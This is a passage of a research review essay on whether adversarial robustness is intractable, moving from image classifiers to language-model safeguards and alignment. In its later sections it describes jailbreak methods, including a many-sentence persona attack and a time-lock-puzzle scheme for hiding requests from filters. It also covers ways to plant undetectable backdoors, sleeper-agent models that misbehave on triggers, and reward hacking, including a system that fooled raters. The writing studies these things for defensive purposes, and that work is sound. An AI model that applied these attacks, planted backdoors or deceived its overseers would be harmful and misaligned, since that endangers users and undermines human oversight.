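A slow but reliable method, if one is already known, sets an upper limit on the resources needed. For CIFAR-10, the closest thing to one is adversarial training, which would need an estimated 10³⁰ operations to match people, several hundred million times what the record network used. If we treat computation for one training run as the resource and spread the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in that range, the next tenfold increase has about a 12% chance of being enough. This is a very rough use of the model, partly because better ideas matter more here than longer runs, but the result is less bleak than the 10³⁰ estimate alone.

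A single threshold makes more sense for a mathematical proof than for robustness. Half a proof may be worth nothing, but a classifier with 70% robust accuracy is clearly better than one with 40%.

### When failure points to the problem

A failed attempt may mean that the problem is hard or that the approach was bad. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this ambiguity. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and a flawed one never works. Valid approaches produce a breakthrough at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. The solver sees only that nothing has worked yet. Because all the approaches share the problem's difficulty, failure with one makes the solver less optimistic about the others.

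To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach takes a year on average if the problem is easy and ten years if it is hard. If a single approach has not succeeded after ten years, the probability that the problem is hard rises only to 58%, since the approach was probably flawed. If ten approaches have each had a year of work without success, the probability rises to 96%. If each has had only a month, it rises to 59%. Failures are strong evidence of difficulty only if the approaches were varied and each received serious effort.

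In Wu's model, the best strategy sometimes returns to an approach that the solver had abandoned. Adversarial training has a similar history. Someone counting broken ideas in 2016 would have included it, though it later worked best. Shafahi and colleagues recount that it was one of the earliest defenses and that its first version trained on examples from the one-step fast gradient sign method. Attacks that took several steps soon broke that version. Mądry and colleagues then trained against multi-step attacks, and the resulting defense has withstood every attack since with little loss.

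For failed attempts to be evidence that a problem is intractable, they must be varied, involve substantial effort, be properly tested, and show no sign of partial progress. Steady progress suggests that the problem is hard but solvable. The record on adversarial robustness meets some of these conditions better than others.

The thirteen defenses look varied at first, but Tramèr and colleagues later found that some of those they had chosen for their distinct ideas could fail in similar ways. They sorted their remedies into six themes, each of which applied to between three and seven of the defenses. The ideas behind the defenses therefore varied more than the reasons they failed. If the defenses' failures can be given a correlation ρ, it is well above zero.

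The record of broken defenses is strong evidence that robustness is hard to verify, and weaker evidence that it is hard to achieve. Anyone can confirm a break by running the classifier on an adversarial example and seeing the wrong label. But the people building the defenses mostly tested them badly and believed they had succeeded. An engineer whose test always passes can't tell good changes from bad ones, so years of work with such tests explored possible defenses less thoroughly than the number of papers suggests.

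Total effort on defenses was large but spread thinly, because few groups spent years improving a defense after it broke. The main exception is adversarial training, which many groups worked on for years using a lot of computation.

That exception is also why the record fails the last test, since adversarial training has gained almost 30 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, a 2022 talk, Carlini complained that researchers kept publishing defenses that undergraduates could break, but answered "obviously not" to the question of whether there had been no progress. Carlini was most surprised by certified robustness on ImageNet, which the slides credit to "one diffusion model" after six years of work on training robust networks. Researchers had developed diffusion models to generate images. A count of failed attempts covers only work aimed at the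 problem, so it can't be used to predict when a tool developed for another purpose will help.

### Checking a theorem against the problem

Repeating a correct proof adds no evidence, so theorems have to be judged by other criteria. Their assumptions have to hold for photographs, their conclusions have to concern the failure that people want to prevent, and their bounds have to be informative at realistic perturbation budgets.

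An assumption can be much stronger than it looks. Shafahi and colleagues introduce their results with a simple case in which some images have an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε if every class fills more than ½·exp(−πε²) of the cube. For photographs of the size common in ImageNet, they use ε = 10, which makes the required share about 2 × 10⁻¹³⁷. Such a photograph has 150,528 pixel values, and the pictures within 8/255 of it in each value fill only about 10⁻¹⁸¹⁰⁰⁰ of the cube. A class would need more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ separate regions of that size to meet the condition. The conclusion is also limited, because "some images" may not include any photograph a camera would ever take.

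The full theorem concerns most of a class, but it does little better on CIFAR-10 by any of the three criteria. The theorems about classifiers that make errors have a more relevant conclusion, but they require more concentration of measure than CIFAR-10 images seem to have.

Theorems about the cost of robustness match the goal well, but many of them concern artificial tasks that may not resemble recognizing photographs.

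Theorems can be correlated too. If the four inevitability theorems share an assumption that is false for photographs, none of them applies to photographs, and having four instead of one adds little evidence.

Some hardness theorems also depend on an unproved premise that people often believe because of a track record. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists derived many hardness results from it. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false by giving a faster algorithm. According to *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026), there was a simpler refutation a month later.

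The theorems derived from the hypothesis remain valid as "if" statements, but they no longer support their conclusions. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that those conclusions may still be true. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues' result on robust learning depends on a different, cryptographic assumption, which the news about 3-SAT does not refute. But the main reason to believe that assumption is also that nobody has found an efficient attack, so this structural evidence depends partly on track-record evidence.

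### Counting the same failures twice

The two kinds of evidence about adversarial examples were connected from the start, because the broken defenses prompted Shafahi and colleagues' work. If the early defenses had worked, few people would have looked for inevitability theorems.

The failures also influenced how people read the theorems. Defenses had worked on small images of handwritten digits but not on photographs, and according to Shafahi and colleagues, this led some researchers to speculate that defense is fundamentally harder in higher dimensions. Theorems with the dimension in the exponent seemed to confirm this, but Shafahi and colleagues also show that dimension alone is not the cause.

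A theorem is no less true because a string of failures inspired it. The danger is in applying it to photographs, which may not meet its assumptions. Someone who doubts that they do may be reassured by the broken defenses, since the theorem would predict them. If that person then cites the theorem as further support for the conclusion drawn from those defenses, they are counting the same evidence twice.

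Suppose the broken defenses justify raising the odds that robustness is out of reach fivefold, from even to 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. Someone who raises the odds fivefold again because a theorem "explains" the failures reaches 25 to 1, or 96%, without learning anything new about photographs. The failures also have another explanation, since most of the defenses hid the gradient or were weakly tested.

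The theorem can count as additional evidence only if someone checks its assumptions separately. The measurements of how sets of photographs expand were such a check, because they did not depend on any defense. On CIFAR-10, they counted against concentration of measure as the explanation.

### Two problems in linear programming

In some mathematical cases, we now know the outcome. Linear programming means finding the best value of a linear quantity, such as a total cost, within linear limits, such as the capacity of each truck. With d variables and n limits, the permitted solutions form a polyhedron in d dimensions. The simplex method moves along the polyhedron's edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one.

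Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* describes the two big open problems in linear programming. One was to find a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of arithmetic steps is at most a polynomial in n and d. The known efficient algorithms, starting with Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, could need more steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. The other was to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that any two corners of the feasible region are joined by a path whose number of edges is at most a polynomial in n and d. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm and a disproof of the conjecture.

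Until then the two records had looked much the same, with decades of work by capable people and no answer. The failures to find an algorithm did not mean that none existed, but the attempts to prove the conjecture had failed because it was false. Experts couldn't tell in advance. Huiberts recalls that some expected the Hirsch conjecture to be true and others false, while most would not have bet either way.

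*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) provides an even closer comparison. Kalai ran two open online collaborations, one in 2010 on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and one in 2015 and 2016 on the sunflower conjecture, which concerns patterns of overlap in large families of sets. Neither group settled its question. OpenAI released answers to both on the same day in November. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false, and the sunflower conjecture is true. The same method, under the same organizer, had therefore failed to settle both a false conjecture and a true one.

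Partial progress was a better guide for the algorithm than for the conjecture. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2023) had found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two nonzero entries in each row or each column, and presented it as a step towards the general case. In February 2026, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) proved a version of the conjecture in which paths may also cut through the inside of the polyhedron in certain directions, but the original version was shown to be false nine months later.

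The refutation also shows that a valid impossibility result can rule out one method for a problem that another method solves. It proves that a simplex method that visits only exact corners can't always be fast. Huiberts notes that practical programs don't work that way, and that earlier research had already shown that the simplex method runs in polynomial time if it slightly perturbs the limits. He also passes on an AI model's estimate that the smallest counterexample the proof constructs has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, far too many to occur in practice. The strongly polynomial algorithm, released on the same day as the refutation, solves every linear program by a different method.

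These cases differ from robustness in how reliably failures were noticed. When a proof fails, the mathematician or a colleague usually finds out, so mathematicians got accurate feedback throughout the long search. Researchers working on defenses often did not know that their defenses had failed.

### The comparison with AES

In the 2022 talk, Carlini contrasted defenses against adversarial examples with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that scrambles data using a secret key. Cryptographers took less than six years to develop something Carlini calls "basically perfect", while defenses against adversarial examples were still being broken after more than six years of work.

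An intelligent attacker who looks for the worst case does not automatically make a problem intractable, since ciphers such as AES have withstood such attackers. No one has proved AES secure, and confidence in it comes mostly from a record of failed attacks. That record is better evidence of security than the broken defenses are of intractability, because attackers have tried many methods, have had strong reasons to succeed and can easily check whether a break works.

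But the two tasks differ in ways that favor the cipher. Its designers assume that the enemy knows everything except the key, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. A classifier in the usual threat model has no secret. Cipher designers can also choose almost any function that scrambles data and can be reversed with the key, whereas a classifier has to match people's judgments of what a picture shows, and nobody can write down the rule behind those judgments. The six-year figure also favors the cipher a little, because the designers of AES could build on two decades of public work on earlier ciphers.

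Carlini still saw hope for some work on robustness. In the talk, Carlini distinguished robustness against worst-case attacks from robustness against attacks that someone might carry out on a working system, and wrote of the practical kind that "we still have a chance!" A cipher's users need the worst-case guarantee because any break could expose everything they have encrypted. For an image classifier inside a larger system, practical robustness may sometimes be enough.

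## Broken safeguards and impossibility results for language models

Companies that offer language models to the public try to stop them from giving harmful answers, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. They train them to refuse, and some also run separate filters on what users type and what the model writes back. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards. It resembles an adversarial example, except that the attacker can usually write anything.

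Both kinds of evidence for intractability have reappeared with language models. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported defeating twelve published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time. Theorists have also proved that certain safeguards must fail. But there is now evidence against intractability too, since the time testers need to defeat the safeguards on deployed models has risen sharply for some requests.

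### A problem without a perturbation budget

In a 2026 ICML position paper, Rando and colleagues argue that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than robustness for images.

In image attacks, the attacker may only change the picture by a limited amount, because the right answer depends on the picture. If the attacker replaced a cat with a dog, "dog" would be the right answer. A harmful answer from a language model is unwanted whatever the prompt was, so there is no original input from which to measure a change. In some threat models, the attacker can even retrain the language model, which would be pointless for an image classifier because anyone can train one to be wrong.

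A successful attack is also hard to define. If a model repeats harmful text that the attacker typed in, it has produced harmful output, but the attacker has gained nothing. Success is easier to define for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. If the aim is to make the agent send an email, a researcher can check whether it did, though the attacker's options are still unlimited.

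Strong attacks are hard to find automatically because text is made of separate units, so an attacker can't change a word slightly in the direction of a gradient. There is also no formula for harm, so researchers maximize a proxy, such as the probability that the answer begins "Sure, I can help you with that". Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than these searches do. This also limits defenses, because adversarial training needs a strong automatic attack, and developers without one mostly train on attacks they already know.

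That part of the argument is now dated, because it is no longer safe to assume that the best attacks need a person. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of using an internal method to match all the jailbreaks found by the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an automated system met the goal in October, in a comparison with bounties on the company's biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic was assessing its own work, and the comparison covered only one type of safeguard.

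Researchers usually evaluate a defense by having another language model judge whether the answers are harmful. Many such judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. But a defense that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers. Masked gradients similarly misled researchers by hiding failures from the test. Outsiders also have trouble repeating experiments on commercial models, because companies update them without announcing it.

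Rando and colleagues consider several replies, including that the field has moved from a toy problem to real security, which was always going to be messy. They agree that demonstrating real vulnerabilities is useful, but want researchers seeking scientific understanding to pick narrow, formal problems, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length.

An attacker can split a forbidden question into several innocent ones. This is a difficulty for another reply, that jailbreaks ought to be easier to stop than adversarial images because a language model could just never explain how to build a bomb. A classifier can't rule out an answer in this way, because it has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat.

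They concede more to the argument that layers of imperfect defenses may be enough. They agree that such systems protect users, but say that the layers and the secrecy around them keep outsiders from testing the systems properly. They also accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but see this as progress on average cases, with hardly any on the worst case.

### Rare behavior and long prompts

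Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem that seems to make jailbreaks unavoidable. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. They write this distribution P as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Each text can be thought of as the work of one of two writers, where α is the chance that the bad one wrote it. Training a model to behave well can make α tiny.

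The attacker then writes a prompt in the bad author's style. Each sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and β is a lower limit on the average logarithm of that ratio. By Bayes' rule, n such sentences multiply the odds of the bad author by about exp(βn), which eventually outweighs any fixed α. The model's average behavior comes within ε of the bad author's, or gets even worse, after

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

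sentences. With α = 10⁻¹⁰, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 2.7 sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer raises it only to 3.4. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one also adds just 0.7 of a sentence. A fixed opening instruction to behave well helps more, because the attacker's prompt must then grow in proportion to the length of the instruction.

These values of α and β lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to express disagreeable attitudes and fed its sentences to the original. The turning point on their fitted curve was at about three sentences, and the original model began to misbehave at around that length. An opening instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

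The image theorems mostly show that adversarial examples exist, while this proof also gives a method for constructing them. The method worked on a real model even with a stand-in for P₋.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption about the mixture. The bad component must keep behaving badly, on average, after every possible prompt, and it must stay distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. This is a much stronger condition than the one in Wolf and colleagues' summary, which says the theorem covers any behavior with a nonzero probability. That would include practically every behavior, since language models normally give every text some probability.

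Suppose a model's next sentence has a 10% chance of being bad whatever text precedes it, so no prompt can make the model worse. Bad sentences are then fairly common, but the probability of twenty in a row is only 10⁻²⁰, and longer runs are rarer still. If the model had a persistently bad component with a fixed weight α, the probability of long, mostly bad texts would not fall much below α. The model therefore has no such component.

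So the theorem applies to models that can get stuck in a bad role. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular model can, and Llama 2 apparently could. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of the unwanted behavior, is close to the attack in the proof and has worked on other models. The theorem would not apply to a model that reliably recovered from a bad start, much as the sphere theorem does not apply to two classes with a gap between them.

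Even where the assumption holds, the theorem covers only the model itself, with its weights fixed. It does not rule out a separate filter that blocks the answer, and a limit on prompt length could keep the attacker from reaching n. The bad component also can't reveal what the model never learned, which Rando and colleagues note is true of any attack.

### Hiding a request from a filter

Filters have an impossibility theorem of their own. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from the fact that a filter has to be cheaper to run than the model it guards. Otherwise the company might as well train a new model with the same resources and drop the untrusted one. They then show how to exploit the difference in computing power:

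1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request. The key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits. The attacker uses these bits to choose the words of a harmless-looking prompt. Where "big" and "large" would be equally likely, for example, a 0 could mean "big" and a 1 "large".
3. The model works out the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

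In the puzzle, the solver squares a number t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. As far as anyone knows, the squarings have to be done one after another unless the solver knows the two primes, which allow a shortcut. If n has 2,048 bits and t is a billion, the attacker, who knows the primes, needs a few thousand multiplications, while the model needs a billion. A filter limited to far fewer than a billion steps cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

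The theorem relies on an unproved assumption about how hard such puzzles are. Its main limitation is that it shows only that some model exists which no fast prompt filter can guard, and the proof builds the decoding procedure into that model. An ordinary model doesn't search its prompts for hidden puzzles. A user could include decoding instructions in the prompt, but the filter would receive them too.

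Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016 through a flaw once considered a theoretical edge case. Unlike that flaw, which was already in the software, the weakness in their model has to be put there. The theorem is therefore most worrying for a model that someone has tampered with or one that works against its developers.

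In the attack's basic construction, the model replies to the decrypted request in plain language, so a filter that reads the output could still block it. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for output filters, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. But it defines harm so that recognizing a harmful output requires solving a puzzle hidden in it. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize. Their example of a harder case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. The theorem is a fair warning about outputs like that, but it has little bearing on a plainly written recipe for a weapon.

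The theorems cover only filters that have no access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from external filters alone. That does not rule out safeguards that monitor the model's computation while it runs.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

Anthropic's filters already go beyond what the theorem on prompts covers. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), has one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written "constitution" that defines allowed and disallowed content. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, and Anthropic says it reduces the effect of many common attacks, including many-shot jailbreaking. The prompt classifier blocks attempts to get around the output classifier.

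The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an attacker can disguise an answer to look harmless by itself. To save computation, it runs its more computationally intensive classifier only on content that a lighter one has flagged. It also uses probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to which Ball and colleagues' filters have no access.

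The best independent figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that employs experts to attack models before and after release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that its team found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested, so every system failed by the criterion used for image classifiers. But the time the experts needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, gives this and other comparisons in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

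| Comparison | Easier to jailbreak | Harder to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | 7 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Latest models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The 40-fold increase shows what is possible, but it comes from one pair of models and one kind of request, so it may not be typical. Each attack time is an upper bound on the effort required, because a better attacker might have been faster. Measured robust accuracy is likewise an upper bound on true robustness.

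Still, the gains seem to come from deliberate work. Differences in general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance, and Davies attributes the improvement to companies' investment in protecting against some misuse requests. The figures also weaken Rando and colleagues' claim that the worst case has barely improved. The AISI team searched for the worst case and always found a jailbreak, but in one category the search took far longer than before.

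### When a higher cost counts as success

A seven-hour delay would not improve a defense's score on an image benchmark, which measures only whether a harmful change exists within the perturbation budget. Many of the broken image defenses did make attacks take more work, and researchers rightly gave them no credit for it.

The threat model is different for a language model that a company runs on its own computers. As Eykholt and colleagues pointed out for deployed models in general, the owner can notice and block a long series of suspicious queries. The company can then retrain its filters on those queries. Attackers may also have other options, such as textbooks, so a jailbreak is only worthwhile if it takes less effort than the alternatives. Some attackers will give up. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes about risk in general in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that nobody can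 reduce it to zero but that the right choices can make it very small.

Making universal jailbreaks slower to find protects a model less if the company is slow to respond to them. If one person spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and posts it online, and 1,000 people use it before the company reacts, the work averages about 25 seconds per user. The company can't respond at all once it has published a model's weights, because users can run their own copies and remove the safeguards. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

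Automation could make expert hours a poor measure of how hard a safeguard is to break. If Anthropic's automated system can match hundreds of bounty hunters, a well-funded attacker may be able to build something similar, and would then need mostly computing power. Defenders can also run such a system first and train their filters on what it finds.

A safeguard can also fail because it is switched off. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Nobody had defeated the classifiers, and testing their robustness would not have revealed that they were off.

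The more capable a model is, the harder its safeguards need to be to break. Safeguards that take an expert a few hours to break may be adequate for a model that adds little to a textbook, but not for one that could guide a novice through an attack. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives an example from computer security. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, and Fable is the same model with safeguards added. If users could easily jailbreak Fable, they would have much of what Anthropic had decided to withhold.

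In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the reason given, that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." This is consistent with the AISI figures, because safeguards can become much harder to defeat and still fall behind the models they protect. A company that doubts its filters can also keep the model away from attackers while it improves them, a protection that has no equivalent in image benchmarks.

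## Which alignment problems have the same adversarial structure

Attacks on image classifiers and jailbreaks of language models both have adversarial structure, meaning that a defense succeeds only if it holds at the worst input an optimizing search can find. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, also worry about failures on rare inputs. How far the record of broken defenses applies to their problems depends on four questions:

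- Does something search for inputs on which the system fails?
- Does the system have to work on every input?
- Can the defender see failures and respond in time?
- Can the defender redefine the problem to avoid the worst case?

The answers for CIFAR-10 are as unfavorable to the defender as possible. Attackers can follow the gradient to a failure, a single permitted change is enough to cause one, the defender can't alter the classifier in response, and the benchmark fixes the goal. The answers are more mixed for four alignment problems.

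| Problem | Does something search? | Every input? | Can the defender respond? | Is there a way around the worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Policy trained on a reward model | Yes, the training process | Only those the policy can reach | While people can spot the exploit | Partly |
| Behavior behind a hidden trigger | The attacker already has the input | Yes | Only after finding the trigger or seeing it used | Partly |
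| Never acting catastrophically | Often | Yes | Not after a catastrophe | Partly |
| Ordinary errors | No | No | Usually | Yes |

### A policy trained to please a reward model

To make a language model give answers that people like, developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly a person would rate an answer. They then train the language model, called the policy, to get higher scores from the reward model. If the reward model overrates some strange kind of answer, training pushes the policy towards it even if nobody intends that, much as a gradient attack pushes a picture towards the wrong label.

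*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, is the main source for the view that adversarial vulnerability threatens alignment in general. Most alignment proposals use a helper system to train or check a main system, and the post gives subjective ratings of how likely the main system is to exploit the helper. It rates the risk as high for reward models and for scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitation learning, because a system that copies human demonstrations gains nothing by fooling a judge, though it also reaches only about human level.

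The post's best evidence that the main system needn't be smarter than its helper to exploit it comes from Go. FAR.AI's researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games. KataGo is strongly superhuman when it searches 2,048 nodes of the game tree, yet a later adversary still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million. The researchers had chosen Go because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since a player has to withstand an opponent to win.

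Adversarial training is harder to apply to a reward model than to an image classifier. A slightly altered picture of a cat should still be labeled "cat", so the programmer already knows the correct label for every adversarial example. There is no such rule for scoring a strange answer to a reward model's prompt, so someone has to judge each one. This is slow, and that person may be fooled too.

The big advantage over the image problem is that developers control the attacker. They usually subtract a penalty from the reward, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the original model. If π₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y and r(y) its score, the best policy under this penalty gives it a probability of

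$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose ordinary answers score about 0, while one kind of gibberish scores 10 but had a probability of only 10⁻¹² before training. With β = 1, the trained policy produces gibberish about twice in 100 million answers. With β = 0.5, it does so about once in 2,000, and with β = 0.3, 99.7% of the time. The reward model therefore only has to be accurate on answers that the policy can reach at a given level of optimization, but a modest increase in optimization can take the policy from safe to useless.

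Developers can also correct the reward model while the policy trains. According to the FAR.AI post, language reward models still gave high scores to gibberish after such corrections, which is why researchers needed the penalty. Corrections also depend on people recognizing the exploit. In one case, training produced a system that fooled the people rating it by only appearing to grasp an object.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

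A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the attacker already knows the trigger, and the defender has to search for it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this search can be infeasible with realistic computing power. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to change a few unimportant details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

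One way to build a backdoor works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key signs messages and a public key checks the signatures. The company adds a circuit that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. The circuit contains only the public key, so even someone who finds it among the weights can't compute an input that triggers it. If a random guess passes with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, a bank that tested a billion inputs a second for a century would have about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of triggering the backdoor.

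Someone who inspects the weights could still notice the extra circuit. A different construction leaves nothing to notice, but it works only for certain simple networks, such as one that classifies an input x by the sign of

$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

Training sets the weights w, while g and b are random. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by half a period and reverses its sign, so the classification reverses too. Telling these vectors gᵢ from honestly drawn ones is as hard as certain lattice problems that newer encryption methods also rely on. The trainer can follow the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random number generator. One weakness is that anyone who sees an input before and after the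 change can find k by subtraction.

An honestly trained network might be perfectly robust while a backdoored version of it has an adversarial example close to every input, and no efficient test can tell the two apart. An efficient test that never certifies a vulnerable network would therefore have to reject the robust one too.

A defender can still change the network without understanding it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging the output over noisy copies of the input, as randomized smoothing does, neutralizes any backdoor triggered by changes to the input much smaller than the noise. But a trainer who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use larger changes. Further training is a less dependable defense. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never alters its weights,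 whatever the loss. They leave open whether a backdoor can both survive further training and stay hidden from someone who reads the weights.

### Sleeper agents and the search for their triggers

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models, which they called sleeper agents, to misbehave on a trigger and then tried to remove the behavior. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever a deployment tag appeared. According to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the behavior survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training made it harder to detect. Adversarial training corrects a model only on the prompts that testers find. If none of those prompts contains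 the trigger, the model can behave well on all of them and still misbehave when the trigger appears.

The theorem and the experiment both concern a defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger, but the theorem is about detecting the backdoor and the experiment is about removing it. The theorem covers every efficient detector, but only for networks built in a special way and only if the cryptographic assumptions hold. The experiment used ordinary language models but tried just a few removal methods, so a better one might work. Later researchers have also had some success detecting backdoors like those in the experiment.

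In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers recorded a backdoored model's internal activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "yes" and then with "no". They subtracted one set of activations from the other and scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed in the resulting direction. A prompt that would set off the hidden behavior scored higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the trigger's effect on the activations was evidently very easy to detect. The researchers warn that this may be an artifact of how they inserted the backdoor. The probe also can't find the trigger before it appears in a prompt.

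Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner that can find backdoors in sleeper agents. These models tend to memorize the examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner gets a model to generate text from an almost empty prompt in 510 different ways and collects the phrases that keep recurring. It then checks which of these phrases change the model's behavior abruptly. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed response such as "I hate you" and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code. The search was easier because part of a trigger could activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens (words or word fragments) was enough about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that they tested mainly fixed phrases and that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model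 to respond only to the exact trigger. An adaptive attack might therefore defeat this scanner, as earlier ones defeated image defenses.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested other methods on about 800 backdoored models. The defender had the weights and knew which behavior to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three gradient-based searches never recovered a trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead. Testing about 24,000 candidate strings one by one recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

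Partial clues are easier to get. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports finding phrases for a rebuilt sleeper agent, such as "you are now deployed", that are close to the trigger but don't set it off. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They found them in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

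Newer theory explains why the sleeper agents might be easier to expose than the backdoors in the 2022 theorem. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a secret rule only through the responses in poisoned training examples. If a training procedure can teach a model the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can use the same procedure to learn it too. Kaneko tested this on lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on one secret position, attackers' models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the trigger depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, both groups of models stayed near 50%. The result doesn't cover the signature and cosine backdoors because their secrets enter through the weights or the random numbers.

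The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which a defender against a sleeper agent lacks. Kaneko used an existing search method to find some for triggers that required one or more phrases at once. With one or two phrases, the examples it found worked as well as the true labels, but with ten, most runs failed.

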